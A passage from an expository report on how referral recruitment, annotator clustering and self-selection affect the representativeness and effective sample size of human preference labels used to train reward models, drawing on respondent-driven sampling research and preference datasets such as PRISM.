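A seed from B reverses the proportions, giving a pool that is 24.5% A. If all 31 people supply equally many labels, the expected rate of choosing the direct response is 0.68 in the first pool and 0.42 in the second. The population and everybody's behaviour are the same in both cases, but a reward model trained on the first pool learns to rank the direct response higher, and one trained on the second ranks the cautious response higher, because the first person hired came from a different group.

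The Volz-Heckathorn weights don't change the estimate of A's share, which stays at 75.5% or 24.5%. Everyone has the same number of contacts, so everyone gets the same weight.

Growing the pool in the same way lowers A's share slowly. After nine waves of referrals, the pool has 1,023 people and is still 59% A. The shape of the referral tree matters more than its size. If each person refers only one other, 31 people form a chain of 30 waves, and A's expected share falls to 58%. If the seed refers all 30 others in a single wave, the pool is 90% A. This is why surveys limit how many coupons each person can hand out. A referral link that 100 people can use in a month allows pools like the one that is 90% A, although most referrers probably bring in far fewer people.

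When there are several seeds, the pool's share of A is the average of the shares in their referral trees. If ten seeds each start a four-wave tree, and eight are from A and two from B, the pool would be about 65% A. If the organisers drew a single seed at random, the expected share would be exactly 50%, but the developer gets only one pool, and its share would probably be far above or below that.

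The figure of 0.9 is invented. Nobody appears to have measured how strongly annotators' contacts cluster by the chatbot answers they prefer, and on many questions the clustering could be weak. An annotator may refer a colleague who has the same training and a similar idea of a good medical answer, but quite different views about how blunt a chatbot should be. The seed's influence would then persist for medical answers but fade quickly for bluntness.

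### Simulated referral surveys

In real referral samples, one person can recruit several others, nobody joins twice, and the sample sometimes includes much of the population. Gile and Handcock couldn't handle all of this with formulas, so they simulated the sampling. They based most of the simulation's settings on a pilot survey of drug users in New York.

The simulation generated 1,000 networks for each setting. Most contained 1,000 people with seven contacts each on average. One fifth of the people had a trait labeled infection, and the task was to estimate that proportion. A typical simulated survey started with 10 seeds, and each participant recruited two people where possible, until the sample reached 500. That usually took four full waves of recruitment and part of another. The seeds were all infected, all uninfected, or chosen without regard to infection.

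Gile and Handcock tried two levels of homophily. At the lower level, a tie between two infected people was five times as likely as a tie between an infected and an uninfected person. At the higher level, it was 13 times as likely. Because infected people were a minority, these ratios imply that only about 56% of an infected person's contacts were infected at the lower level and 76% at the higher. For an uninfected person, about 11% and 6% of contacts were infected. The second eigenvalue is the difference between the two groups' shares, about 0.44 at the lower level and 0.71 at the higher. Both are below the 0.8 in the worked example. With these values, the 31-person calculation would give pools that are 56% and 68% A.

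The Volz-Heckathorn estimates showed no appreciable bias when seeds were chosen without regard to infection, even with few waves, but they were biased towards one group when all the seeds came from it. This bias was larger with 20 seeds and four waves than with 6 seeds and six waves, because the shorter chains stayed closer to their starting points. It was also larger when the seeds were infected than when they were uninfected, because infected people were the smaller group and referred one another far more often than random mixing would produce, so chains took longer to leave that group. By the same reasoning, an annotator pool that starts in a small, close-knit profession could take longer to broaden than one that starts in a large, loosely connected one.

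Higher homophily made the bias from one-sided seeds much worse. With neutral seeds, it left survey estimates right on average but multiplied their variance by 3.5.

In the simulations, discarding the seeds and the first wave before analysis removed nearly all the bias, but discarding the second wave as well brought it back in the opposite direction. For example, suppose there are 20 infected seeds and infected people recruit only each other. The seeds and the first two waves then contain $20 + 40 + 80 = 140$ of the population's 200 infected people, leaving at most 60 for the later waves that the analyst keeps.

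Although recruiting each person only once uses up the pool, it also limits bias and variance. When Gile and Handcock let people join more than once, both became far larger, because a chain could circulate among the same infected people indefinitely. In an ordinary survey, recruiters run out of friends in their own group and have to recruit from other groups. The wave-by-wave calculation above ignores this, so it suits a vendor that draws on a huge population better than one that has already hired much of a rare speciality.

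In the second case, the contact weights themselves introduce bias. If a survey recruits nearly everybody, people with many contacts are hardly more likely to be in it than people with few, yet the Volz-Heckathorn formula still gives those with many contacts less weight. Gile and Handcock found a substantial bias when infected people had only 10% more contacts than uninfected people. When infected people had three times as many contacts and the sample covered 95% of the population, even the highest estimates were less than half the true value.

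### A referral sample checked against a census

In simulations, people refer their contacts according to rules the researcher wrote. Checking how real people's referrals shape a sample requires a population whose make-up is already known. McCreesh, Frost and colleagues (2012) had such a population for their unusual study in rural Uganda, *Evaluation of Respondent-Driven Sampling*. They surveyed male heads of household in 25 villages where a medical research programme held a census every year. They knew the age, tribe, religion and wealth of nearly all 2,402 men, and compared the referral sample with those records.

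Ten seeds and the men recruited after them each received three coupons, although for part of the study the researchers gave coupons to only half the recruits because too many men were arriving for interviews. Men received soap, salt or school books worth about a dollar for taking part, and again for each successful recruit. The sample reached 927 men in 54 days. One seed produced 8 recruits and another 241, and four of the ten accounted for 77% of all recruitment.

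On most traits the sample looked much like the population. Its first 250 members didn't do as well, and comparing them with the full sample shows the seeds' influence wearing off:

| Share of men who were | Population | First 250 recruits | Full sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic | 60% | 73% | 62% |
| From village Y | 4% | 15% | 6% |
| Under 30 | 22% | 10% | 14% |
| In the wealthiest group | 26% | 20% | 18% |

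The first two rows fit the random-walk model. Early chains overrepresented one religion and one village, and later waves mostly corrected this. The full sample covered 39% of the population, which limited how large its errors could be. Strong homophily doesn't always distort estimates. In *Evaluation of the role of location and distance in recruitment in respondent-driven sampling* (McCreesh, Johnston and colleagues, 2011), 71% of recruits lived in the same village as their recruiter, although no village held more than 9% of the men. This doesn't seem to have biased the other estimates much, because the villages were fairly similar. Clustering by a trait among annotators likewise distorts the labels only to the extent that people with and without the trait choose differently.

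The last two rows don't fit the model. Young men and wealthy men were still underrepresented after as many as 16 waves. McCreesh and colleagues tried to correct for this with the Volz-Heckathorn formula and an older one that also uses the pattern of referrals between groups, but each moved only about a third of the estimates closer to the truth. The typical error was 6 percentage points before correction and 7 after, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 50 to 74% of the time. The weights failed because the underrepresented men didn't have markedly fewer contacts than other men. Recruiters of every age brought in too many men over 50, so the problem didn't show in the pattern of referrals between age groups either.

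A follow-up study found that the young and the wealthy were missed at different stages of recruitment. McCreesh, Copas and colleagues (2013), in *Respondent Driven Sampling*, interviewed recruiters a second time and had them list the men they had offered coupons. By their accounts, 18% of men in their twenties received an offer, compared with 33% of men over 50. Among men who received one, age made no clear difference to whether they joined. Interviews with villagers suggested that young men received fewer offers because their neighbours didn't consider a young unmarried man with his own home a head of household, although the census did.

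Wealthier men also received fewer offers than most and were less likely to act on them, presumably because a bar of soap was worth less of their time. Among men reported to have a coupon, 69% of the wealthiest group joined the study, compared with 85% of the poorest. The evidence for this second step is weaker because only 66% of recruiters came back for the interview, and their reports may have been less complete for some groups than for others.

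Both problems could easily occur among annotators. A company may want anybody with relevant knowledge, while its referrers think only of people with impressive titles. Mercor's suggestions about whom to refer would encourage that. Pay that attracts a graduate student may not interest a senior partner in a law firm. Mercor's records would probably show the second problem better than the first. Its referral dashboard tracks people from sign-up through application, offer and hiring, but it has no entry for anyone who never received a link or ignored one.

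The Ugandan survey was in some ways an easy case, because the men weren't hiding, most of them belonged to a single connected network, and taking part carried little risk. A single survey also can't show how much the results would vary between sets of seeds. No study appears to have made the same comparison for annotators, which would require knowing a whole population's preferences in advance.

### Why referral records can't separate homophily from choice

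People who mostly refer others like themselves may mostly know people like themselves, which is homophily, or they may know many kinds of people and pick the similar ones, which is a form of differential recruitment. Survey researchers have often confused the two. *Identification of homophily and preferential recruitment in respondent-driven sampling* (Crawford, Aronow and colleagues, 2015) defines each separately.

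They measure homophily as the correlation, across pairs of people, between having a tie and sharing the trait. To measure differential recruitment, which they call preferential recruitment, they calculate for each referral the share of the recruiter's still-available contacts who had the same trait as the recruiter. This share is the chance of a match if the recruiter picks at random. They then subtract the average of these chances from the actual rate of matches. A value of 0.2 means that recruiters chose people who shared their trait 20 percentage points more often than if they had picked at random.

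The 0.9 in the worked example could come from either source:

- Everyone's contacts are 90% from their own group, and people refer at random.
- Everyone's contacts are split evenly, and people are nine times as likely to pick a given contact from their own group as one from the other.
- Everyone's contacts are 75% from their own group, and people favour such a contact three to one, since $0.75 \times 3 / (0.75 \times 3 + 0.25) = 0.9$.

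The records would look the same in all three cases, with nine referrals in ten staying inside the group. A referral record shows whom somebody picked, but a researcher can't tell whether the pick was biased without also knowing who else was available.

Crawford and colleagues prove that this problem is nearly universal. Even if every participant truthfully reports how many contacts they have, the records determine the two quantities only when the referral tree contains practically every tie the participants have. That is very unlikely in a real social network, where friends of friends know each other and most contacts never get a coupon. The records can still limit the possible values to a range.

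To see how wide the range is in practice, they used a survey of 527 people who injected drugs in Hartford, Connecticut. The team there had done something surveys rarely attempt and asked participants to name their contacts. Outreach workers who knew the community then matched the names, aliases and photographs, which produced a map of 2,626 people. With the map, the researchers could calculate how strongly recruiters favoured people like themselves, and compare the answer with what the ordinary referral data would have allowed:

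| Trait | Value from the full map | Range allowed by referral data alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.004 | −0.19 to 0.53 |
| Crack cocaine use | −0.001 | −0.27 to 0.45 |
| Homelessness | 0.045 | −0.22 to 0.50 |

Recruiters in Hartford showed almost no preference for people like themselves on gender or crack use, and only a slight one on homelessness. But someone with only the usual data couldn't have ruled out a very strong preference for similar people, or a moderate preference for dissimilar ones. The ranges for homophily also included zero for all three traits. Even the referral records were less reliable than they looked, because 119 participants later said they had given a coupon to someone other than the person who brought it in. Public posts of a referral link could make a company's records less reliable in a similar way.

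Longer referral chains fix only one of these problems. When people refer contacts at random, homophily slows the pool's approach to the right mix but doesn't prevent it. A preference that everyone shares changes the mix the pool eventually reaches. Suppose that people in both groups have 10 contacts each, half of them from A, and that everybody is twice as likely to refer a given contact from A, perhaps because A's members have the credentials a company asks for. Then every wave after the seed is two thirds A, however long the chain runs. The Volz-Heckathorn weights are all equal because everyone has the same number of contacts, so weighting leaves A's share at two thirds, and the rate of choosing the direct response settles at 0.63 instead of 0.55.

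A population that really is two thirds A, where people mix freely and refer at random, would produce the same records. Members of A and B would both refer someone from A two thirds of the time, and everyone would report 10 contacts. The uncorrected estimate of two thirds is right for this population but 17 points too high for the other one. Gile and Handcock simulated a much milder referral bias, in which recruiters were 20% more likely to pick an infected contact. It raised the estimates by about the same amount whichever seeds they used.

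The measure that Crawford and colleagues use can also miss a shared preference like this, because they defined it by similarity to the recruiter. In the example, A's members pick their own group about 17 points more often than chance, and B's members pick theirs 17 points less often. Two thirds of the recruiters belong to A, so the average is only about 6 points. A developer who wants to detect the shared preference should look at each group's referrals separately, and needs some record of the contacts who weren't chosen.

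Mercor may already hold part of such a record, because referrers can upload a LinkedIn file of their contacts, which the company matches against its open jobs. For referrers who do this, Mercor could in principle count the eligible contacts and compare the people they referred with the people they passed over. This would cover only referrers who chose to upload a file, and LinkedIn contacts aren't necessarily the people somebody would think of recommending. The files also don't show which chatbot answers the contacts prefer, so the comparison would have to rely on visible traits such as profession or country. Its usefulness would depend on how closely those traits are related to the labels.

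## Counting how many independent opinions the data contain

A dataset of 50,000 preference labels holds 50,000 independent opinions only if 50,000 separately chosen people each gave one. Developers usually fit reward models as if this were true. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write out this standard assumption, which treats each label as a random draw from the whole population. But an annotator who prefers blunt answers in one comparison will probably prefer them in the next, so a second label from that person adds less information about the population than a label from someone new would.

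### Many labels from few people

Suppose that each annotator gives $m$ labels, that each label has variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two labels by the same person have correlation $\rho$. The variance of one person's average is

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\left[m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right].$$

Independent labels would give $\sigma^2/m$, so the repetition multiplies the variance by

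$$\text{design effect} = 1+(m-1)\rho.$$

A design effect is the variance of an estimate under the actual sampling method divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent labels that would give an equally precise estimate.

If 40 annotators, about as many as InstructGPT had, each give 1,250 labels and $\rho$ is 0.05, the design effect is 63.45 and the 50,000 labels are worth about 788 independent ones. In the running example, sampling error in the rate of choosing the direct response would typically be 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.2 if all the labels were independent. More labels from the same people hardly help. At 10,000 labels each, the dataset has 400,000 labels and an effective sample size of 798. The effective sample size can never pass $40/0.05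 = 800$, because the uncertainty that remains comes from which 40 people the developers hired.

The value 0.05 is illustrative, but it doesn't require strong personal tastes. It would arise if annotators' own rates of choosing the direct response varied around 50% with a standard deviation of 11 points. The two groups in the running example differ much more than that on disputed prompts, where members of A choose the direct response 80% of the time and members of B 30%. There, $\rho$ is the variance of the personal rates divided by the variance of a single label:

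$$\rho = \frac{0.25^2}{0.55 \times 0.45} \approx 0.25.$$

On these prompts, 40 annotators can never provide more information than about 160 independent labels, however many labels they give. On prompts where everyone has the same chance of choosing each response, $\rho$ is zero and the effective sample size depends only on the number of labels. A dataset's effective sample size therefore depends on the question a developer is using it to answer.

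Heavy contributors lower the ceiling further. In Anthropic's early dataset, roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the labels, or 4% each if they contributed equally. Their squared shares sum to $20 \times 0.04^2 = 0.032$. Even if thousands of others had split the remaining 20%, the pool would be no more precise than one of about 31 equal contributors ($1/0.032$). At $\rho = 0.05$, the 162,000 comparisons would be worth at most 625 independent ones. PrivacyAlign's 3,516 annotations from 599 people would be worth about 2,800 at the same $\rho$, if everyone labelled equally often.

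Rankings also inflate the count. A contractor who ranks nine responses produces 36 pairs, but the pairs are not all independent. If the contractor ranks the first response above the second and the second above the third, the first must also rank above the third.

### Evidence on how alike one person's labels are

Nobody appears to have published a value of $\rho$ for annotators' pairwise choices. Some papers report an "intraclass correlation" for preference data, but this usually measures how much different people agree about the same item. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), for example, reports about 0.27 for the average of five readers, meaning that about 27% of the variance in such averages reflected real differences between the pairs of texts and the rest was reader noise. This figure doesn't show whether each reader's deviations went in a consistent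 direction, which is what $\rho$ measures.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each annotator was in two public preference datasets, and a rough value for the correlation can be worked out from its scores. In MultiPref, one of the two datasets, the scores averaged 0.646 and most lay between 0.5 (no better than guessing) and 0.8. If a score is the chance that an annotator's label matches the consensus, this spread implies a correlation between 0.02 and 0.10, depending on whether "most" means 95% of annotators or two thirds. The true value is probably lower, because some of the spread is estimation error. This correlation also reflects only how often annotators match the consensus, so it leaves out any differences in taste between equally reliable annotators.

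Ratings on a scale show clearer personal differences. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) used PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100. A reward model's predictions of these scores had a typical error of 25.52 points when the same conversion from reward to score was used for everyone. Adjusting the conversion to each of 1,394 raters cut the error to 23.33, which is roughly 16% less squared error. But most of the gain came from allowing for people who score everything high or low. That habit doesn't affect pairwise choices, because adding ten points to both responses doesn't change which one wins.

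Raj also tested whether six background traits, including age, education and political orientation, could replace the individual adjustments. Only gender had a detectable effect, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in raters' baselines. If pairwise choices behave similarly, adjusting for annotators' demographic groups won't remove much of the clustering, so developers need an identifier for each annotator.

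The clustering may be stronger within a topic. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that for most people in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, ratings within a theme varied less than in a random baseline for the same person. This could be because people have settled views on particular subjects, but items on one theme may also be similarly harmful.

Careless annotation can lower $\rho$ while biasing the estimated preference rate. Liu and colleagues model careless annotators as people who sometimes choose at random. If everyone in the running example did this on half of the disputed prompts, A's rate would fall to 0.65, B's would rise to 0.40, and $\rho$ would drop from 0.25 to about 0.06. The effective sample size would increase, but the labels would estimate a population rate of 0.525 instead of 0.55.

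Developers who keep annotator codes can estimate $\rho$ themselves. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) uses a suitable model that splits each rating into an overall mean, a dialogue effect, an annotator effect and noise. The annotator variance divided by the sum of the annotator and noise variances is the correlation between one person's ratings after adjusting for differences between dialogues. Preference labels need a version of this model for yes-or-no data, and each label has to record something meaningful, such as whether the annotator chose the more direct response. If it records only whether they chose the response on the left, the annotator effect will mostly measure a habit of clicking on one side.

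### Annotators who share a vendor or a recruiter

The formula above assumes that annotators are independent, but people who work for the same vendor may share training, instructions and working conditions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) give an example with 1,000 annotators who each provide one label and are grouped in clusters of 200. A correlation of 0.1 within clusters gives a design effect of 20.9, so the 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose 0.1 for illustration and say that no direct measurement exists for RLHF annotators.

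When every annotator comes from one such cluster, hiring more of them eventually stops helping. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) expresses the mean squared error of an average over $k$ annotators as

$$\text{bias}^2 + \gamma V + \frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k},$$

where $V$ is the variance of one annotator's error and $\gamma$ is the correlation between two annotators' errors. Only the last term shrinks as $k$ grows. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, an unlimited number of annotators is no more precise than 10 independent ones.

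Referral creates a more complicated dependence, because people close together in the referral tree are more alike than people far apart. Under the random-walk model, in which everyone refers contacts at random, the group memberships of two people $d$ referrals apart in the running example have correlation $\lambda^d$, where $\lambda = 0.8$ is the second eigenvalue of the referral matrix. The correlation is 0.8 between a recruiter and a recruit, and 0.64 between two recruits of the same person.

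Distance weakens the correlation, but distances in a branching tree grow slowly. When everyone refers two people, nine waves produce 1,023 people, none of them more than 18 referrals apart. In a single chain of 1,023 people, most pairs are hundreds of referrals apart. Averaging $\lambda^d$ over all pairs gives these results when the seed is equally likely to come from either group:

| Pool | Design effect for A's share | Equivalent random sample | Typical error in A's share |
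|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of 31 people | 12 | 2.6 people | 31 points |
| Tree of 1,023 people | 64 | 16 people | 12.5 points |
| Chain of 1,023 people | 9 | 114 people | 4.7 points |

The chain's design effect stays near 9 however long the chain gets, while the tree's keeps growing. Rohe (2017), in *Network driven sampling; a critical threshold for design effects*, proved where the threshold between these two behaviors lies. If $m$ now stands for the average number of people each participant refers, the design effect stays bounded as the sample grows when $m$ is below $1/\lambda^2$ and grows with the sample when $m$ is above it. Above the threshold, the standard error shrinks only in proportion to $n^{\log_m \lambda}$, where $n$ is the number of people.

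In the example the threshold is $1/0.8^2 \approx 1.56$, and two referrals per person exceed it. Since $\log_2 0.8$ is about $-0.32$, halving the standard error of a large referral sample takes about 8.6 times as many people, compared with 4 times as many for a simple random sample. Starting more trees works better than growing a single one. Ten 31-person trees from unrelated seeds give a pool of 310 people equivalent to about 26 independent people, which is more than the single tree of 1,023 people provides.

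Rohe's proof lets the same person join more than once. A labelling company wouldn't allow that, but Rohe also simulated sampling without repeats, drawing up to 500 people from networks of 10,000 with two referrals per person on average. As the sample grew, the design effect stayed roughly flat when $\lambda$ was 0.6 and rose quickly when it was 0.8, as the theory predicts. The threshold matters only for opinions related to the split in the network. If annotators' contacts cluster by profession, but doctors and lawyers are about equally likely to like blunt answers, the clustering does little harm to estimates of how many people like them.

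We don't know $\lambda$ for annotators. Gile and Handcock simulated two levels of homophily, with eigenvalues of about 0.44 and 0.71, which give thresholds of 5.2 and 2.0 referrals per person. Two referrals per person would be well below the first threshold and about equal to the second.

### Confidence intervals that are too narrow

In *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, Goel and Salganik (2010) measured these losses by simulating referral surveys on real social networks. One network contained 4,430 people in Colorado Springs, including many sex workers and drug users, and the other 84 were friendship networks in American schools. They ran 10,000 surveys per network, each starting from ten seeds and stopping at 500 people. They assumed that everyone referred contacts at random and accurately reported how many contacts they had.

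The estimates were right on average but varied widely between surveys. The median design effect was 11.0 in Colorado Springs and 5.9 in the schools. At those values, a sample of 500 people is about as precise as 45 independent people in Colorado Springs and 85 in the schools. Yet in more than half of the 91 referral surveys covered by one review, researchers had assumed a design effect below 1.5 when choosing their sample size.

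The usual confidence intervals understated the error. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of surveys, but across traits these intervals contained it in only 42 to 65% of surveys in Colorado Springs and 44 to 72% in the schools. Rohe attributes this to how the intervals are calculated. The method resamples the data as a chain, with one referral per person, although the real recruitment branched. A chain never crosses the threshold, so the intervals keep shrinking at the ordinary rate while the true error shrinks more slowly.

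Some of the variation probably came from the simulation's design. Goel and Salganik allowed people to join repeatedly, and half of the schools had 753 or fewer students in the network, so a sample of 500 would contain many repeats. Gile and Handcock found much less variance when each person could join only once. But in the Ugandan survey, where each man joined only once, the intervals that McCreesh and colleagues calculated still missed the truth far too often. Bias probably caused part of that failure, since the sample underrepresented young and wealthy men.

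### Resampling people instead of labels

A developer can estimate the uncertainty without knowing $\rho$ by resampling whole annotators, a method known as a cluster bootstrap. For a pool of 40:

1. Draw 40 annotators at random from the pool, putting each one back before the next draw. Some people will come up several times and others not at all.
2. Build a dataset from all the labels of the people drawn, including a person's labels twice if that person came up twice.
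3. Refit the reward model and record the result of interest, such as the average score gap between direct and cautious responses.
4. Repeat a few hundred times. The standard deviation of the recorded results estimates the standard error.

Resampling individual labels would break up each person's set of choices and treat them as independent. Refitting a large reward model hundreds of times takes a lot of compute, so a developer might refit only its final layer or start with simple choice rates. Some checks need no refitting. For example, Raj put an interval around the improvement on PRISM by resampling users 4,000 times, which required only each user's errors.

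Researchers who evaluate models already make similar corrections. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calculates standard errors for tests whose questions come in related groups. In real examples, these standard errors were up to three times as large as the uncorrected ones.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, show the effect of ignoring who gave each rating. They used DICES, a dataset in which 123 people all judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. They simulated two models, one matching the human ratings and one with a share of its ratings scrambled, and tested whether they could detect the difference. With 5,000 ratings and 30% scrambled, the p-value for accuracy (smaller means stronger evidence of a difference) was 0.019 when they drew raters afresh for each conversation and 0.045 when they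 kept the same raters across conversations. With 20% scrambled, the difference in accuracy was significant at 25,000 ratings when raters were drawn afresh, but not even at 50,000 when they were kept the same.

When annotators are recruited by referral, the developer should resample branches of the referral tree. *Consistency for the tree bootstrap in respondent-driven sampling* (Green, McCormick and Raftery, 2020) describes the procedure. It draws seeds with replacement, then draws with replacement from each chosen seed's recruits, then from their recruits, until the branches end. Each time it draws a person, it includes all of that person's labels. Resampling along the branches preserves the similarity between recruiters and recruits.

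Green and colleagues proved that the method gives correct intervals in large samples, but only below Rohe's threshold and with many seeds. Each seed's tree must become small compared with the square root of the total sample size, which suggests dozens of seeds for a pool of 1,000 people. With a single seed, the first step always draws the same person, so the intervals can't reflect how the pool might have differed with another first hire. *General regression methods for respondent-driven sampling data* reports that the tree bootstrap consistently does better than older methods but tends to overstate uncertainty. In Rohe's simulations, it overstated uncertainty when $\lambda$ was small and understated it when $\lambda$ was large.

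Rohe's version keeps the shape of the referral tree but draws each new person according to how often one group referred another. It also adds an imaginary common recruiter for the seeds, since organisers tend to find their first recruits in the same places. Its intervals were wide enough in his simulations, where the older chain method's nominal 90% intervals sometimes contained the true value only 10% of the time. But someone has to choose the groups, and if annotators cluster by a trait that nobody recorded, a recruit's preferences can depend on more than the recruiter's recorded group.

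This seems to be common. Verdery, Mouw and colleagues (2015), in *Network Structure and Biased Variance Estimation in Respondent Driven Sampling*, tested five traits in 215 university and school networks. The standard variance formulas assume that a recruit's trait depends only on the recruiter's, and this assumption failed in every network. Yet most samples simulated from those networks passed a test of the assumption, so a researcher with one sample usually couldn't have detected the problem. A developer whose pool was recruited by referral should probably try several groupings and report the widest interval.

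None of these methods can correct a bias in who joined the pool, because they resample only the people already in it.

### Dividing a labelling budget

Spreading the same labels over more people raises the effective sample size dramatically. For 50,000 labels:

| Annotators | Labels each | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.05 | If ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,250 | 788 | 160 |
| 400 | 125 | 6,944 | 1,563 |
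| 5,000 | 10 | 34,483 | 15,385 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

New annotators cost money to recruit and train, so one label each is rarely sensible. If bringing in a person costs as much as $c$ labels, the design formula gives the most precision for the money when each person supplies

$$m = \sqrt{c\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

labels. Suppose that $c$ is 200 and $\rho$ is 0.05. The best number is about 62 labels each. For the price of 40 annotators with 1,250 labels, a developer could hire 221 people and collect about 13,700 labels, with an effective sample size of roughly 3,400 instead of 788. The drawback is that fewer labels cover fewer prompts, and a reward model has to generalise to new prompts as well as to new people.

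Developers also have to decide how many people should judge each item, and studies differ on this. Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item. They summarise two earlier studies by overlapping teams, which found that adding ratings per item often made comparisons between models more reliable than adding items did. In one of those studies, 1,000 or fewer ratings in total were enough if more than 10 people rated each item. In contrast, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rankings of systems were more stable with one rating on each document than with two ratings on half as many documents.

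The goal of the evaluation explains some of this disagreement. In Pandita and colleagues' new experiments, measures that compared the whole spread of human answers worked best with many raters per item. On a large dataset of toxic comments, measuring accuracy against the most common answer required the smallest budget with one rating per comment. A developer needs many people to judge a particular pair to find out whether opinion on it splits 55 to 45 or 90 to 10. For an average over many prompts, it is better to add new prompts, provided that new people judge them too, since three labels per prompt from the same 40 annotators still represent only 40 people.

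These experiments compared finished models and didn't train reward models. Some of their most efficient designs used 40 to 100 raters on only 10 to 25 conversations, far too few conversations to train a reward model that generalizes. A reasonable compromise would be to collect one label on most prompts, spread over as many annotators as the budget allows, and have a few dozen people judge each of a smaller set of disputed prompts. The developer could then measure how people divide on those prompts, and estimate $\rho$ for them if each annotator judges several.

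## Finding out whether the people left out would have answered differently

A pool that looks nothing like the target population can still give accurate labels. If older people rarely join but choose the same responses as younger people, their absence does no harm. In the running example, groups A and B are equally large. If a share $a$ of the labels comes from A, the pool's rate of choosing the direct response misses the population's rate by

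$$(a-0.5)\times(p_A-p_B),$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two groups' own rates. The error is zero if both groups supply half the labels or if they choose alike. Developers can check the groups' shares against a census or a list of users. Checking whether the groups choose alike is harder, because some of the people they need to ask never joined. The formula also assumes that the members of A who joined choose like the members of A who didn't.

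### How much damage a tiny correlation does

The identity that Bradley and colleagues applied to the vaccine surveys doesn't need this assumption. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived it as follows. Let $G$ be 1 for a person who would choose the direct response and 0 for anyone else. Let $R$ be 1 if the dataset includes that person's answer, and let $f$ be the share of the population it includes. The average answer in the dataset is the population average of $RG$ divided by $f$. Subtracting the population average of $G$ leaves

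$$\text{error} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,G)}{f} = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\;\sigma_G.$$

The second step works because a covariance is a correlation ($\rho$) times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. This is only algebra, so it holds however people entered the dataset.

Suppose a product has 100 million users, one million of them volunteer a rating, and the correlation between volunteering and preferring the direct response is 0.005. Then $f$ is 0.01, the square root is about 9.95, and $\sigma_G$ is about 0.5. The error is 2.5 percentage points, so the volunteers' rate is 57.5% instead of 55%. A random sample of $n$ users typically misses by $\sigma_G/\sqrt{n}$. Setting the two errors equal gives

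$$n = \frac{1}{\rho^2}\times\frac{f}{1-f} = \frac{1}{0.000025 \times 99} \approx 404.$$

The million volunteers are about as accurate as 404 users drawn at random.

A small difference in volunteering rates is enough to produce a correlation of 0.005. In this example, 1.045% of people who prefer direct responses volunteer, compared with 0.945% of those who prefer cautious ones. Even with a correlation this small, the usual 95% interval for a million answers would run from 57.4% to 57.6% and miss the true rate by a wide margin. The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) attributes this paradox to error bars that cover only sampling error when they should cover total error.

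Collecting more ratings helps less than weakening the correlation. Doubling the number of volunteers to two million at the same correlation increases the equivalent random sample from 404 people to 816. Keeping the original one million volunteers and halving the correlation increases it to 1,616.

Meng found a correlation $\rho$ of about −0.005 in a survey that asked people before the 2016 US presidential election whether they would vote for Donald Trump. As with the vaccine surveys, an official count made the calculation possible. Nobody can estimate $\rho$ from the sample alone, because everyone in it has $R=1$ and there is nobody with $R=0$ to compare them with. The correlation also depends on the question. The same pool might be nearly unbiased about which of two summaries is clearer and badly biased about how a chatbot should discuss abortion.

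### How far groups differ

Studies that compare groups of annotators give some idea where to expect a correlation. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk to 21 language models and rate the responses. They recruited everyone through Prolific, including samples matched to the census in the United States and Britain. They asked for some of the conversations to be about personal values or controversial subjects, where they expected disagreement.

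The models' ranks varied with who was rating. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral-7b rose seven places among participants in Africa, Llama-7b fell seven places in Asia, and PaLM 2 fell four places in the United States. But ratings from random groups of 100 participants barely separated the top ten models, so a model's rank in a small regional group could shift several places by chance. Ranks also varied with the subject of conversation. Zephyr-7b did well on controversial subjects and poorly in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 did the reverse. A group that talks about controversial subjects more often could therefore rank the models differently even if its members judged each response as everyone else would.

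Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everybody. They drew groups of people from the census-matched samples, picked the model each group rated highest on average, and measured how well it suited the wider population. They did this with random groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, and with groups of 100 drawn only from men, only from White participants, or only from people aged 45 and over.

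Smaller random groups were more likely to pick a worse model. In the American sample, the models chosen by 100 men suited the population less well than those chosen by 100 people drawn from the whole sample. Groups of 100 White participants chose models that suited the population slightly better than those chosen by mixed groups, but left non-White participants worse off. A developer who checked only overall satisfaction would therefore have preferred the all-White groups. These groups may have done better overall because a more uniform group gives a steadier average, and that average is close to the majority's view.

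In the American sample, the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they compared it with up to three others. Many people would still prefer a different model even if the pool were perfectly representative.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes a larger comparison called HUMAINE, with 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain and 28 models. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, then picked a winner or declared a tie. The researchers recruited by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and each of the 22 resulting groups supplied at least 1,848 comparisons. They work for Prolific, which sells access to participants and so benefits if clients think demographics matter.

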